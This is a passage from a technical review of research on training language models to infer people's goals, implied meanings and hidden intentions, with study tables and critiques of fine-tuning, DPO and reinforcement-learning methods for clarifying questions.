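The complete method did slightly better than the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 0.730 with a step-by-step prompt. But most of the improvement came from the summaries, which raised F1 from 0.659 to 0.724 without any training on goals. Fine-tuning on cleaned labels added another 0.028, which could be partly noise because repeated grading has a standard deviation of 0.016. On the full recordings, fine-tuning left the F1 of Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B almost unchanged. For the other small model, Qwen2 VL 7B, it raised F1 on websites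 from 0.563 to 0.610 but lowered it on phones from 0.538 to 0.506.

The clearest effect of the cleaned labels was to raise precision by 0.095 and lower recall by 0.056. Cohen and colleagues explain that the model was wordier without fine-tuning, so it mentioned more right facts and more wrong ones. Fine-tuning may therefore have mainly taught it to write short descriptions and leave out doubtful details, which is useful but different from getting better at inferring goals.

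Bad labels can also make it harder to measure the harm they do. For 100 of the phone recordings, experts watched what the person did and wrote a new description of the goal. The model fine-tuned on full recordings scored slightly worse than the same model with a prompt when judged by the original labels (0.565 against 0.580), but clearly worse when judged by the experts' descriptions (0.590 against 0.652). The original test understated the gap because the fine-tuned model had learned from labels with the same faults as those in the test.

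None of these comparisons isolates the benefit of the goal labels. A suitable control would fine-tune the same model on equally many one-sentence descriptions of what the person did, without saying why. If the model trained on goal labels did better on unfamiliar kinds of task, the labels would be the likely reason. Apparently no one has published such an experiment on a current model, or one that trains a model on goal labels and then tests it on hidden constraints. The best evidence of transfer to new situations still comes from studies using wikiHow and the ATOMIC family, and the models in those studies are several generations old.

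### One action, several goals

Zhang and colleagues found that some of their wikiHow questions had more than one reasonable answer. For the step "practice swings", the expected goal was to play golf, but another option was to play the drums, which is also a good reason to practise swings. To remove such cases from the test, they kept only questions on which all three workers chose the expected answer, which left 1,703 of the 4,800 candidate questions about goals. Some of the others must have failed because a worker was careless, but a loss of nearly two-thirds suggests that ambiguity is common. The workers checked only the test candidates, so similar questions presumably remain in the training data, where they train a model to reject plausible goals.

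Removing ambiguous cases makes for a fair test, but they are probably some of the most useful cases for training, provided that the data also include the circumstances. Suppose each training example consists of an action *A*, its circumstances *C* and a goal *G*. The most that a model can reduce its average loss by paying attention to the circumstances is

*H*(*G* | *A*) − *H*(*G* | *A*, *C*)

where *H*(*G* | *A*) is the uncertainty about the goal for someone who knows only the action, and *H*(*G* | *A*, *C*) is what remains once they know the circumstances too. If every action in the data has a single goal, there is no uncertainty to remove, and a model can ignore the circumstances at no cost. ATOMIC has the opposite problem. It lists several motives for the same event but gives no circumstances, so a model can learn that people make coffee for various reasons but not how to tell which one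 applies.

The balance of goals in the training data also affects how much a model gains from using the setting. If 90% of coffee-making examples show a friend being helpful, 10% show a barista at work, and the setting always reveals which, then using the setting lowers the model's loss on the goal label by about 0.47 bits per example. With equal numbers of friends and baristas, it lowers the loss by a full bit. The smaller gain when one goal is rare is one reason why ordinary data may leave a model relying on the typical motive.

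Contrasting cases would correct this by pairing the same action with different circumstances and goals, such as making coffee in a friend's kitchen and behind a café counter. Zhang and colleagues' control against guessing used the same principle, since the options alone did not reveal the answer and a model had to read the question. Training examples for hidden constraints could follow paired tests such as Li and colleagues' car wash and gift card.

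If half of the people who make coffee in such pairs are baristas, the model may overestimate how often people make coffee for work when it knows nothing about the setting. The best guess then is the typical motive. Mixing the pairs with ordinary examples should help. A model could also learn a new shortcut, such as associating the word "counter" with paid work, so the clues would have to vary, and some kinds of clue should appear only in the test.

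The theoretical case for training on contrasting pairs is fairly strong, but it seems nobody has tested it on goal labels by comparing equal numbers of paired and unpaired examples. Measuring selectivity before and after training would show whether the pairs had taught the model to recognize when a goal or constraint applies, or had only changed the answer it gives most often.

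## Fine-tuning on implied meaning

Besides training models on labels for why someone acted, researchers have trained them on conversations labeled with what a speaker meant. *Understand the Implication* (Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Ami, who asks John, "Can you make a cake?" John replies, "Can birds fly?" Ami understands him to mean that of course he can. This is an implicature, a meaning that a speaker conveys without literally saying it.

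Paul Grice's theory of conversation, which Sato and colleagues summarised in their prompts, explains how Ami does this. Grice held that people who talk to each other normally follow four maxims:

- Quantity: say as much as the conversation needs, and no more.
- Quality: say only what you believe and have evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear.

John's reply seems to break the maxim of relation, but Ami assumes that he is still cooperating. Everyone knows that birds can fly, so the answer to his question is obviously "yes". His reply becomes relevant if he means that Ami's question has the same answer.

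Ami works out what John would have to mean for his reply to make sense. An onlooker similarly works out what the woman looking into her coin purse beside a pile of laundry would have to want. But John chose his words so that Ami would understand him, while the woman isn't trying to communicate. The person who asks whether to walk or drive to the car wash isn't hinting that the car has to be there. The errand requires it, whether or not the asker has thought of it. A model could therefore become very good at understanding hints and still miss hidden constraints.

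### The yes-or-no test

*The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) tested models on 600 exchanges with an indirect answer. In one, Esther asks Juan whether he can come to her party on Friday, and he says, "I have to work." The researchers wrote each exchange twice, ending one version with "which means no" and the other with "which means yes". A model was correct if it gave the right version the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. People averaged 86.2%.

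Some of the models had no training after pretraining, some had been fine-tuned on conversations, and others had been fine-tuned on tasks with written instructions. For the last group, some developers had written one instruction for a whole dataset, and others had written a new one for every example.

| Further training | Model | No examples in the prompt | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-3 175B | 57.7% | 68.7% |
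| None | Cohere 52B | 58.5% | 65.1% |
| Conversations | BlenderBot 2.7B | 53.4% | 53.3% |
| One instruction per dataset | Flan-T5 11B | 60.8% | 61.7% |
| One instruction per example | Cohere Command 52B | 60.2% | 75.4% |
| One instruction per example | text-davinci-001 | 72.3% | 74.5% |
| One instruction per example | GPT-4 | 81.8% | 82.0% |

Ruis and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on varied instructions is important for understanding implicatures. The best evidence comes from two Cohere models, because Cohere made one of them, Command, by fine-tuning the other. Command's advantage appears only when the prompt contains examples. These seem to teach the format of the answer, since examples with random labels worked just as well for Command. OpenAI hadn't published how it trained its models, so their high scores may have other causes. When the examples in the prompt also included written-out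 reasoning, GPT-4 reached 86.5%, about the human average.

These are old models, but newer ones don't all do well on such exchanges. *PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026) tested eight models on 718 items from the same collection, with built-in reasoning off or minimal. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 85.8% in English, and the other seven scored between 62.6% and 75.1%. Qwen3-4B beat the larger Llama 3.3 70B by ten points, although a survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls model size an important predictor of this kind of competence.

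### Training on right and wrong reasoning

Ruis and colleagues compared finished models, so their results give little guidance on what the training data should contain. Shengguang Wu, Shusheng Yang and colleagues addressed this more directly in *Rethinking Pragmatics in Large Language Models* (2024), which graded models on free-form answers. According to Sravanthi and colleagues, the paper showed that preference tuning works better than supervised fine-tuning when the data contain only labels. One plausible reason is that a hint can have several acceptable interpretations, and supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce just one.

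Sravanthi and colleagues added reasoning to the labels. They started from Circa, a dataset of questions with indirect answers that people had labelled "yes" or "no". They had GPT-4o mini write new indirect answers to the questions in Circa and in Ludwig, the collection Ruis and colleagues used. They report a total of about 66,200 items, but the published splits add up to 63,210, of which 45,509 were for training.

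Each item has a correct and an incorrect line of reasoning. GPT-4o mini wrote the correct one, a one-line explanation, from the question, the indirect answer and the right label. When the researchers supplied the wrong label to get the incorrect one, its explanations usually still supported the right label. A linguist therefore wrote 50 templates for the incorrect reasoning, and the researchers picked one at random for each item. One template for a wrong "yes" reads, "Y explicitly agrees with the question, providing an unambiguous 'yes.'"

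Supervised fine-tuning uses only the correct reasoning and label. The loss has the same form as COMET's:

*L*<sub>SFT</sub> = −Σ log *P*<sub>θ</sub>(*g*<sub>t</sub> | *x*, *g*<sub>1</sub>, …, *g*<sub>t−1</sub>)

The prompt *x* contains the instructions and the exchange. The target output *G* is the line of reasoning followed by the label, and *g*<sub>t</sub> is its *t*-th token (a word or part of a word). *P*<sub>θ</sub> is the probability under a model with weights θ.

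Direct preference optimization (DPO) compares two outputs for the same prompt. *G*<sub>W</sub>, the "winning" output, is the correct reasoning with the right label, and *G*<sub>L</sub>, the "losing" output, is the template with the wrong label:

*L*<sub>DPO</sub> = −E[log σ(β*ψ*(*G*<sub>W</sub>) − β*ψ*(*G*<sub>L</sub>))]

*ψ*(*G*) = log(π<sub>θ</sub>(*G* | *x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*G* | *x*))

π<sub>θ</sub>(*G* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives to the whole output *G*, and π<sub>ref</sub>(*G* | *x*) is the probability from a frozen copy of the model made before training. *ψ*(*G*) is therefore positive if training has made *G* more likely and negative if it has made *G* less likely. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>) turns the difference between the two outputs into a number between 0 and 1. E is the average over the training examples, and β is a positive constant.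 A larger β keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.

At the start of training, the model and its copy are identical, so both values of *ψ* are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose training then halves the probability of the correct output and divides the probability of the incorrect one by 100. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.52, even though the correct output has become less likely. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two values of *ψ*, so a model can lower it mainly by making the incorrect output less likely.

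### What the reasoning added

Sravanthi and colleagues trained three small models with each method, once with reasoning and once with labels alone. The table shows F1 scores averaged over three test sets of indirect answers, where guessing would score about 50.

| Model | No further training | Supervised, labels only | Supervised, with reasoning | DPO, labels only | DPO, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
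| Llama 3.2 1B | 56.5 | 44.8 | 82.3 | 67.9 | 81.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 70.9 | 71.4 | 78.4 | 80.8 | 82.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 69.6 | 82.2 | 93.3 | 88.5 | 84.2 |

Reasoning helped in five of the six comparisons. The paper's headline improvement of 11.12% over label-only training is roughly the average difference in F1 points across the six comparisons. More than half of it comes from supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.2 1B, where training on labels alone made the model worse. The other five differences average 5.8 points.

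The label-only models may have been undertrained. They made one pass through the data at a learning rate of 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, which is very low for supervised fine-tuning, and each example gave them only a few tokens to learn from. In a separate run on Circa alone, label-only supervised fine-tuning lowered Gemma 2 2B's score to 20.2, far below guessing, which the researchers attribute to garbled output. The models trained on reasoning also write an explanation before they answer, so some of their improvement may come from the extra text they generate at test time.

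Comparing each model with itself before fine-tuning avoids the problem of weak label-only training. Supervised fine-tuning with reasoning raised the three scores by 25.8, 7.5 and 23.7 points and brought Gemma 2 2B level with the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, which had no further training and scored 93.1. These gains are substantial, but GPT-4o mini wrote the indirect answers in two of the three test sets, as well as many of the training answers and all of the correct explanations, so the models may partly have learned its style.

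With labels alone, DPO beat supervised fine-tuning for all three models, which agrees with *Rethinking Pragmatics*. Sravanthi and colleagues say that adding reasoning reverses the order, but it clearly did so only for Gemma 2 2B. Llama 3.2 1B scored almost the same with both methods, and Qwen2.5 1.5B still scored higher with DPO.

The templates may be one reason why reasoning helped DPO less. If someone asks whether an area is crowded and the reply is "It never sleeps", a good explanation would mention that the area is always full of people. The templates contain no such details because each has to fit any exchange. A model can therefore identify the incorrect reasoning without using the exchange, and it can lower its loss by avoiding 50 stock sentences. This isn't possible in label-only DPO, where the two outputs are just "yes" and "no". Supervised fine-tuning doesn't use the templates,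 so this problem doesn't affect its results.

To check whether the models had learned spurious patterns, the researchers swapped the correct and incorrect reasoning in the training data. Scores fell to as low as 2% with supervised fine-tuning and by 25% to 30% with DPO. They take this as evidence that the models had benefited from correct reasoning, but a model that had only learned to recognise templates would also score lower after the swap. A better check would use incorrect reasoning written for each exchange in the same style as the correct reasoning.

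GPT-4o mini judged that 29% of Gemma 2 2B's remaining wrong answers followed a correct explanation. In one case, a colleague who was asked whether they had big plans for the weekend said, "I have a number of things to do this weekend". The model explained that this person probably had significant commitments, but then answered "no". Jo's car-wash trials included the same kind of failure, in which the model mentioned that the car had to be there but still recommended walking.

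### From "yes" to a purpose

Sravanthi and colleagues also report an improvement of 16.10% on pragmatic tasks that weren't part of the training. They tested only Gemma 2 2B, on two groups of tasks. One consists of three datasets in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, mostly with figurative language. The other covers Ludwig, presuppositions (what a sentence takes for granted) and reference (what a word like "there" points to). The 16.10% is the average of four differences between training with reasoning and training on labels alone:

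| Tasks | No further training | Supervised: labels only → with reasoning | DPO: labels only → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative language and inference | 59.0 | 57.3 → 62.3 | 57.7 → 58.8 |
| Ludwig, presupposition and reference | 31.6 | 27.7 → 63.3 | 39.6 → 62.4 |

One of the four differences, 35.7 points, accounts for more than half of the total. It depends heavily on the reference task, where the model trained on labels alone scored only 4.3, which suggests that it often failed to answer in the required form. The same may be true of the model without further training, which scored 15.8, so it's hard to tell how much of the later rise to 69.3 reflects better understanding. Ludwig isn't really a new task, because the training data contain the same questions with different answers. On figurative language, where none of these problems is obvious, supervised fine-tuning with reasoning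 gained 3.3 points over no further training, and DPO with reasoning gained nothing.

This is some evidence of transfer from one kind of implied meaning to another, but inferring an everyday goal requires more. With yes-or-no labels, the model only has to choose between two answers to a question it is given. In an example from Ruis and colleagues, Esther asks to use Juan's stapler, and he says, "Here's the key to my office." The label would be "yes", but Juan has also conveyed that the stapler is in his office and that the office is locked. An assistant sent to fetch the stapler would need all of this information.

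Even a full account of what someone meant may not include their purpose. Ami asks John whether he can make a cake and learns that he can, but John still doesn't know whether she wants him to bake one for a party or is just curious. The training data treats "yes" as the complete answer, so the model never has to infer why Ami asked.

Training only on indirect answers could also teach a model to find hints where there are none. A useful test would keep the words the same and change the situation. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) does this with questions. When a timid guest says "Don't you feel cold?" to a host sitting beside an open window, it is a request to close the window. In other situations, it could be an offer to turn on the heating or just a question. The model receives the question and the situation and has to choose among five interpretations.

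On 400 difficult items, 12 models scored between 45% (GPT-5 nano) and 67% (OpenAI's o3), while people averaged 88%. These scores probably exaggerate the gap, because Arai and Ren kept only items on which at least four of five people agreed, then favoured those where people disagreed with a model. The errors are still informative, since models often chose interpretations that went further than the situation justified. When an older sibling asked a younger one who was struggling with groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?", people understood an offer of help. One model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." More practice at inferring implied meaning might not correct this.

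### Larger models and practical instructions

In *PragReST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) retested both earlier approaches on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, which reason before they answer. They adapted Sravanthi and colleagues' supervised method and *Rethinking Pragmatics*' strongest version of DPO, which updates only some of the model's layers. PRAGMEGA is the multiple-choice test that Sato and colleagues used for their prompts, and Ludwig is the yes-or-no test.

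| Training | Qwen3-8B: PRAGMEGA | Qwen3-8B: Ludwig | Qwen3-14B: PRAGMEGA | Qwen3-14B: Ludwig |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 73.4% | 80.3% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| Supervised, with GPT-4o mini's reasoning | 69.8% | 82.8% | 81.1% | 83.2% |
| DPO on some layers | 67.5% | 80.0% | 77.5% | 83.5% |

The supervised method improved only the Ludwig scores, and Park and colleagues point out that its training data include an augmented version of Ludwig. The standard errors are about 3 points on PRAGMEGA and 1.5 on Ludwig, so most of these differences could be due to chance. Still, the results don't show the large gains that Sravanthi and colleagues found with 1B to 2B models. Larger models have less room to improve, and the adaptation may have weakened the method because the new explanations came after the model's own reasoning.

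Park and colleagues' own method does better. The model writes its own scenarios, questions and answers, and filters out poor ones. It then answers the questions, following instructions to compare what the speaker said with what they would probably have said if they had meant something else. For instance, John could have said "No" if he couldn't bake, so his question about birds must mean something different. The researchers then fine-tune the model to produce the same reasoning without these instructions.

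Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on 2,759 such examples raised its score from 81.7% to 85.2% on PRAGMEGA and from 82.7% to 85.2% on Ludwig. Adding a stage of reinforcement learning brought the scores to 85.8% and 86.5%, close to the human averages of about 86% on both tests. A control with the same two stages but no instruction to compare alternatives reached 84.6% and 84.3%. Most of the gain on PRAGMEGA and a good part of the gain on Ludwig therefore came from training on implied meaning in general. Comparing alternatives may also have helped, but the differences from the control are small relative to the standard errors.

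Training reduced literal readings on PRAGMEGA from 30 to 15 and missed intentions from 40 to 22, but it didn't reduce unsupported inferences, the equivalent of over-activation for implied meaning. A paired test measures both whether a model recognizes implied meaning and whether it avoids reading too much into remarks. A model with these results has improved only at the first.

The method also worked on GPT-OSS-20B, raising its PRAGMEGA score from 68.1% to 77.5%. This model was among those that favoured walking to the car wash in Li and colleagues' distance sweep. Running the sweep and the paired questions on it before and after the training would directly test whether practice with implied meaning helps with hidden constraints.

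*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to practical requests, although it didn't involve fine-tuning any models. A speaker tells the model which coloured blocks to stack but sometimes leaves out the colour or the number. The natural inference is that the new stack should match the last one. When the speaker always meant this, GPT-5.1 made the inference 98% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 92.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 88.8%. These models could fill in a missing detail without special training.

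They were much worse at learning when to stop relying on the inference. A second speaker left out just as many details, but the matching stack was wrong for eight of the 12 incomplete instructions. In one version of the game, a correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question deducted 5. Relying on the inference earns 10 points per incomplete instruction with the first speaker but loses 3.3 on average with the second. Asking earns 5 with either, so the best policy is to ask only the second speaker. GPT-5.1 asked almost no questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked each speaker about 12 questions, and Claude Opus 4.5 asked the first speaker 8.5 and the second 9.5.

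When Bila and colleagues asked for confidence ratings instead, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave noticeably lower ratings for the second speaker's incomplete instructions. The difference between the speakers affected their ratings but not when they asked for clarification. Sravanthi and colleagues' data couldn't teach a model to use that difference when deciding whether to ask, because every indirect answer is labelled "yes" or "no", and asking what the speaker meant is never the right response.

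## Rewarding a model for recovering a hidden intention

Unlike training on yes-or-no labels, reinforcement learning can teach a model to ask what someone meant, because the trainer can reward a useful question as well as a good answer. To score either, the trainer must know what the person wants. Researchers usually start with a full description of an intention, hide part of it from the model, and base the reward on how much of the hidden part the model recovers or fulfils. Suppose someone wants a picture of a red car on a wet street at night with a cat on the left, but the model sees only "a picture of a car". If it finds out about the colour, the street and the cat but not the time of day, it might receive a reward of 0.75 for recovering three of the four hidden details.

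The reinforcement learning methods below also compare each response with the model's other attempts at the same request. If four attempts score 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, the average is 0.5. Training then makes the first attempt more likely and the last one less likely, and neither reinforces nor discourages the other two. A detail that the model guesses in every attempt therefore gives none of them an advantage.

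### Stating a likely purpose before answering

Someone who asks "Should I quit my job?" may want help comparing options, or may be exhausted and want to understand why. Amirizaniani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering*, trained models to infer the purpose behind a question before answering it. Their method, IAP (Intent Aware Personalization), has the model reason about the question, list the person's likely intentions, reason again using the list, and then write an answer.

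The hidden part is a set of points that a good answer should address for this particular person. The questions come from LaMP-QA, a collection of personal questions about art and entertainment, lifestyle, and society. A judge model, Qwen2.5-32B, scores the answer from 0 to 2 on each point. The average, rescaled to between 0 and 1, is the main part of the reward:

*r* = λ<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>pers</sub> − λ<sub>2</sub>*r*<sub>contrast</sub> − λ<sub>3</sub>*r*<sub>length</sub>

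*r*<sub>pers</sub> is the judge's score, *r*<sub>length</sub> penalises a list of intentions longer than 400 tokens, and the λs are weights. *r*<sub>contrast</sub> compares the answer with a generic one, which a frozen reference model writes without any instruction to consider intentions:

*r*<sub>contrast</sub> = λ · similarity(answer, generic) + max(0, μ(generic) − μ(answer))

Here μ is again the judge's score. The first term penalises an answer for resembling the generic one, and the second penalises it for scoring lower.

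The judge never checks whether the listed intentions are right, so the researchers don't have to label them. But this also means the list may just be text that helps the model write a high-scoring answer.

In IAP, the model receives a question and a narrative in which the person explains their situation, although Amirizaniani and colleagues describe the task as inferring intentions from a single question. In their example, the person reports constant exhaustion, wonders whether it is burnout, and mentions having enough money to make a change. The model has to pick out what matters in this explanation, which is easier than inferring an aim the person hasn't hinted at.

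Across six models, IAP beat the strongest alternative by an average of about 7.5%. This is a relative gain, from roughly 0.506 to 0.544 on a scale from 0 to 1. For four of the models, the strongest alternative was supervised fine-tuning on the best of five answers that the model itself had written. The table gives average scores over the three topics:

| Model | Strongest alternative | IAP without the contrast term | Full IAP |
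|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.4090 | 0.4180 | 0.4497 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.4210 | 0.4124 | 0.4565 |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 0.5458 | 0.5424 | 0.5789 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.5507 | 0.5555 | 0.5753 |
| Mistral Small 24B, instruction-tuned | 0.5398 | 0.5322 | 0.5950 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.5678 | 0.5678 | 0.6065 |

Without the contrast term, IAP averages 0.505, which is no better than the alternatives. So listing intentions and rewarding personalised answers weren't enough, and the whole gain depends on discouraging generic answers. That may be a good way to stop a model from giving everyone the same list of pros and cons, but the penalty also applies when someone asking whether to quit their job wants such a list, as some people do.

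The gain also depends on how many attempts the model makes at each question during training. With five attempts, the setting in the table, IAP clearly beats the alternatives. Its average score is 0.507 with three attempts and 0.522 with seven. Amirizaniani and colleagues chose five after comparing these settings, apparently on the test questions, since the five-attempt scores match the main results for five of the six models. The improvement on new questions would therefore probably be smaller.

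They also replaced the model's list of intentions with random intentions from another question, or removed it. On questions about art, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.41 with its own list, 0.20 with random intentions from the same topic and 0.07 with none. Amirizaniani and colleagues conclude that the lists capture what people want. But a wrong purpose should mislead a model more than a missing one, and every model scored higher on every topic with random intentions from that topic than with none. Some of the drop from removing the list probably occurs because the model had learned to write its answer after one.

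### Training a model to ask first

A model trained with IAP has to answer even when its best guess is poor. In *Tell Me More!*, Qian, He and colleagues (2024) trained a model to ask questions instead. For their benchmark, IN3 (Intention-in-Interaction), GPT-4 wrote over 1,300 tasks, such as finding the best yoga class "in my city". Starting from GPT-4's suggestions, human annotators then marked which tasks were vague, which details were missing and how important each one was. The name of the city has the highest importance, because no search can work without it, and what the person means by "best" is one level lower.

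The researchers had two copies of GPT-4 act out conversations about these tasks, one as the user and one as an assistant that could see the annotations. They fine-tuned a small model on the conversations to produce Mistral-Interact. The fine-tuning was supervised, so the model learned to reproduce the assistant's questions, and nothing measured whether a question led to a better result.

Mistral-Interact recovered over 70% of the most important missing details and was right more than 85% of the time when judging whether a task was vague. But 95 of the 108 test tasks were vague, so a program that called every task vague would be right 88% of the time. A fair test would contain as many clear tasks as vague ones.

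A misunderstanding wastes more work when the assistant runs for a long time before the user sees anything. Deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports, may take half an hour. A product manager who asks for a report on deep research agents may care only about commercial products but get a report about academic methods. *IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, February 2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B to question the user before such an agent starts.

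They began with 50 research tasks that had detailed instructions and grading rubrics. They removed the explicit constraints from the instructions and used these as one set of hidden intentions. They took another set from the rubrics, choosing requirements that depend on the user's preferences and that an agent couldn't look up. They arranged questions about these intentions in a graph, so that a question comes up only after the ones it depends on. By following different paths through the graph, they turned the 50 tasks into 371 conversations with a total of 2,347 turns.

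The model receives a reward for each question:

*R* = 2*R*<sub>content</sub> + *R*<sub>format</sub> if the question incurs no penalty

*R* = −2*P* + *R*<sub>format</sub> if it incurs a penalty *P*

A program computes *R*<sub>content</sub> by converting the question and the relevant hidden intentions into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings. *R*<sub>content</sub> is the similarity between the question and the closest intention. *R*<sub>format</sub> is 1 for a single question, 0.5 for two at once and 0 for more. A single question with a similarity of 0.7 therefore has a reward of 2.4. The first time the model repeats itself, *P* is 2 and the reward is −3.

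The penalties apply only in a second stage of training, which adds conversations with a simulated user. The simulated user is a program that flags repeated and irrelevant questions and uses a language model to answer the rest based on the hidden intentions. After training on the written conversations alone, the model tended to repeat questions and ignore what the user had told it.

When the trained model asked nine questions per task, 36.4% of them matched a hidden intention, and together they covered 27.5% of the intentions. (The paper swaps the definitions of these two measures, as its results for shorter conversations show.) The best competing method reached 21.1% and 18.5%, and the clarification step built into OpenAI's research agent reached 11.3% and 7.0%. IntentRL did much better than both, but it still missed nearly three-quarters of the user's hidden intentions. Asking 12 questions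 recovered little more and led to slightly worse reports.

The reports improved for all four research agents that Luo and colleagues tested. The average score rose from 36.6 to 44.9 for OpenAI's agent and from 39.4 to 42.1 for Tavily's. But the researchers had removed constraints from these requests, so there was always something worth asking. They left the requests unchanged on another benchmark, which pairs each task with a user profile. IntentRL gave the best personalisation there too, but for three of the four agents it beat the next-best method by less than a tenth of a point, on scores of about 6 to 7.

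In one comparison, scores on written conversations were a poor guide to performance in live ones. Luo and colleagues used the first-stage reward formula to grade the model's questions in existing conversations. The full method scored 2.43, as did the version without the penalties and the version without the second stage. With the simulated user, however, 36.4% of the full method's questions matched a hidden intention, compared with 12.7% without the penalties and 22.9% without the second stage.

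### Removing known details from a full description

IntentRL rewards a question for resembling a hidden intention, regardless of how useful the answer is. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, October 2026) rewards the final result instead. A language model split each detailed description of a photograph into at least 20 details, each with a yes-or-no check such as "Is the car red?" The researchers removed one to 15 details, and another model rewrote the rest as a natural request.

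The assistant, Qwen3-8B, sees only this request. It questions a simulated user who has the whole description but has instructions to answer only what the assistant asks. Then it writes a full description for an image generator, and a judge model looks for the missing details in it. The reward is

*u*<sub>rec</sub> = Σ *w*<sub>i</sub>χ<sub>i</sub>(*y*) / Σ *w*<sub>i</sub>

Both sums run over the removed details. χ<sub>i</sub>(*y*) is 1 if the description *y* contains detail *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and *w*<sub>i</sub> is the detail's importance. All the weights were 1 in training, so the reward was the share of removed details that the assistant recovered. This reward didn't require anyone to write example questions or define what makes a question good.

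One simulated user was patient and answered as many questions as there were missing details. The other could stop at any point. If *B* is the largest number of questions allowed, the probability that this user answers no more than *b* of them is

Pr(*p* ≤ *b*) = (*b*/*B*)<sup>1.5</sup>

With a limit of ten questions, the user has about a 35% chance of stopping by the fifth, and the average user answers six or seven.

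The table gives the share of missing details that each assistant recovered in tests with the patient user:

| | Untrained | Trained with patient user | Trained with impatient user |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 14.8% | 13.6% | 18.2% |
| One question per missing detail | 27.7% | 78.2% | 76.4% |

Training made little difference when the assistant couldn't ask questions, so it must have improved the assistant's questions far more than its guesses. Practising with an impatient user had no clear benefit. Even when the test user was impatient, the assistant that had practised with one recovered 65.9% of the details, compared with 69.1% for the assistant that hadn't.

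The assistants were worse at deciding when to stop. When M R and colleagues let them choose, they asked fewer questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. This isn't surprising, because the assistants learned what to ask during training but never controlled how many questions they asked.

They also learned to ask questions that were 22 to 37 words longer on average. The instructions call for questions about one detail at a time, but the reward doesn't penalize length, and a long question can bring out several details at once. After M R and colleagues adjusted for the number and length of the questions and answers, the advantage of training fell to between 6 and 17 points. This probably overcorrects, since a good question may well get a longer answer, but some of the original gain surely came from asking for more at a time. IntentRL's format score would have discouraged such questions.

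M R and colleagues then tested the assistant that had trained with the patient user on real people. In 456 rounds, 76 participants each saw a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered questions for as long as they wanted, up to 15. Half the rounds used the trained assistant and half the untrained one. These are the averages per round:

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
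| Words exchanged | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in similarity, description to reference description | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |
| Gain in similarity, image to photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The trained assistant gained about twice as much similarity as the untrained version, with fewer questions and in less time, although people had to read and write more words. This is good evidence that practice with simulated users can carry over to real ones. But the gains are small in absolute terms, and M R and colleagues didn't measure whether people liked the images better. They compared the assistant only with its untrained version, so a good prompt or a stronger model might do as well. The participants also had the photograph in front of them the whole time, while someone planning a birthday party may not know what they want until asked.

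### What simulated users and judges get wrong

People stopped earlier with the better assistant. The simulated user couldn't do this because its patience doesn't depend on the quality of the questions. M R and colleagues suggest that people stop once they feel they have communicated enough, but the longer questions may instead have tired them. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, which call for different simulated users.

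A simulated user can also give bad answers. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan tested this kind of questioning in November 2026 on 500 formal planning problems, without training any models. The problems come from five small worlds, such as one with blocks to stack and one with rovers that collect data. In each problem, a person has two to six goals, and the researchers withheld one to five of them from the model. They gave the model the person's intended plan, which contains clues to the withheld goals. For example, if the plan has a rover calibrate its camera, the person probably wants a photograph.

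In the first experiment, the researchers told the models to name all the person's goals, and none of the models asked a question. That is only weak evidence about everyday assistants, since the prompt called for an answer and not a conversation. In the second experiment, they told the models to ask questions and passed these to another model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, which played the person. The table shows how often two models named every goal without adding any false ones:

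| World | Gemma 4 26B: no questions | Gemma 4 26B: after asking | Qwen3.5 27B: no questions | Qwen3.5 27B: after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Childsnack | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Driverlog | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellite | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Asking helped a lot with the blocks but barely helped elsewhere, and Qwen3.5 did worse in four of the five worlds. With a second wording of the prompt, which had produced worse results without questions, asking helped Gemma 4 in all five worlds and Qwen3.5 in three. The models also invented more goals after asking. With the first wording, the share of answers that included a false goal rose from 17% to 33% for Gemma 4 and from 11% to 36% for Qwen3.5. This resembles over-activation, because the models acted on goals the person didn't have.

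The simulated person may be responsible for much of this. DeepSeek received the true goals and the questions but not the plan, whereas more than four-fifths of Qwen3.5's questions were about how the plan related to the goals. A respondent who hasn't seen the plan can't explain why it includes a certain step. According to Sikes and Sreedharan, DeepSeek also made false statements, such as that the problem file listed every goal. At other times it listed all the hidden goals, which left the model nothing to infer. The results after asking are therefore a poor measure of the quality of the models' questions.

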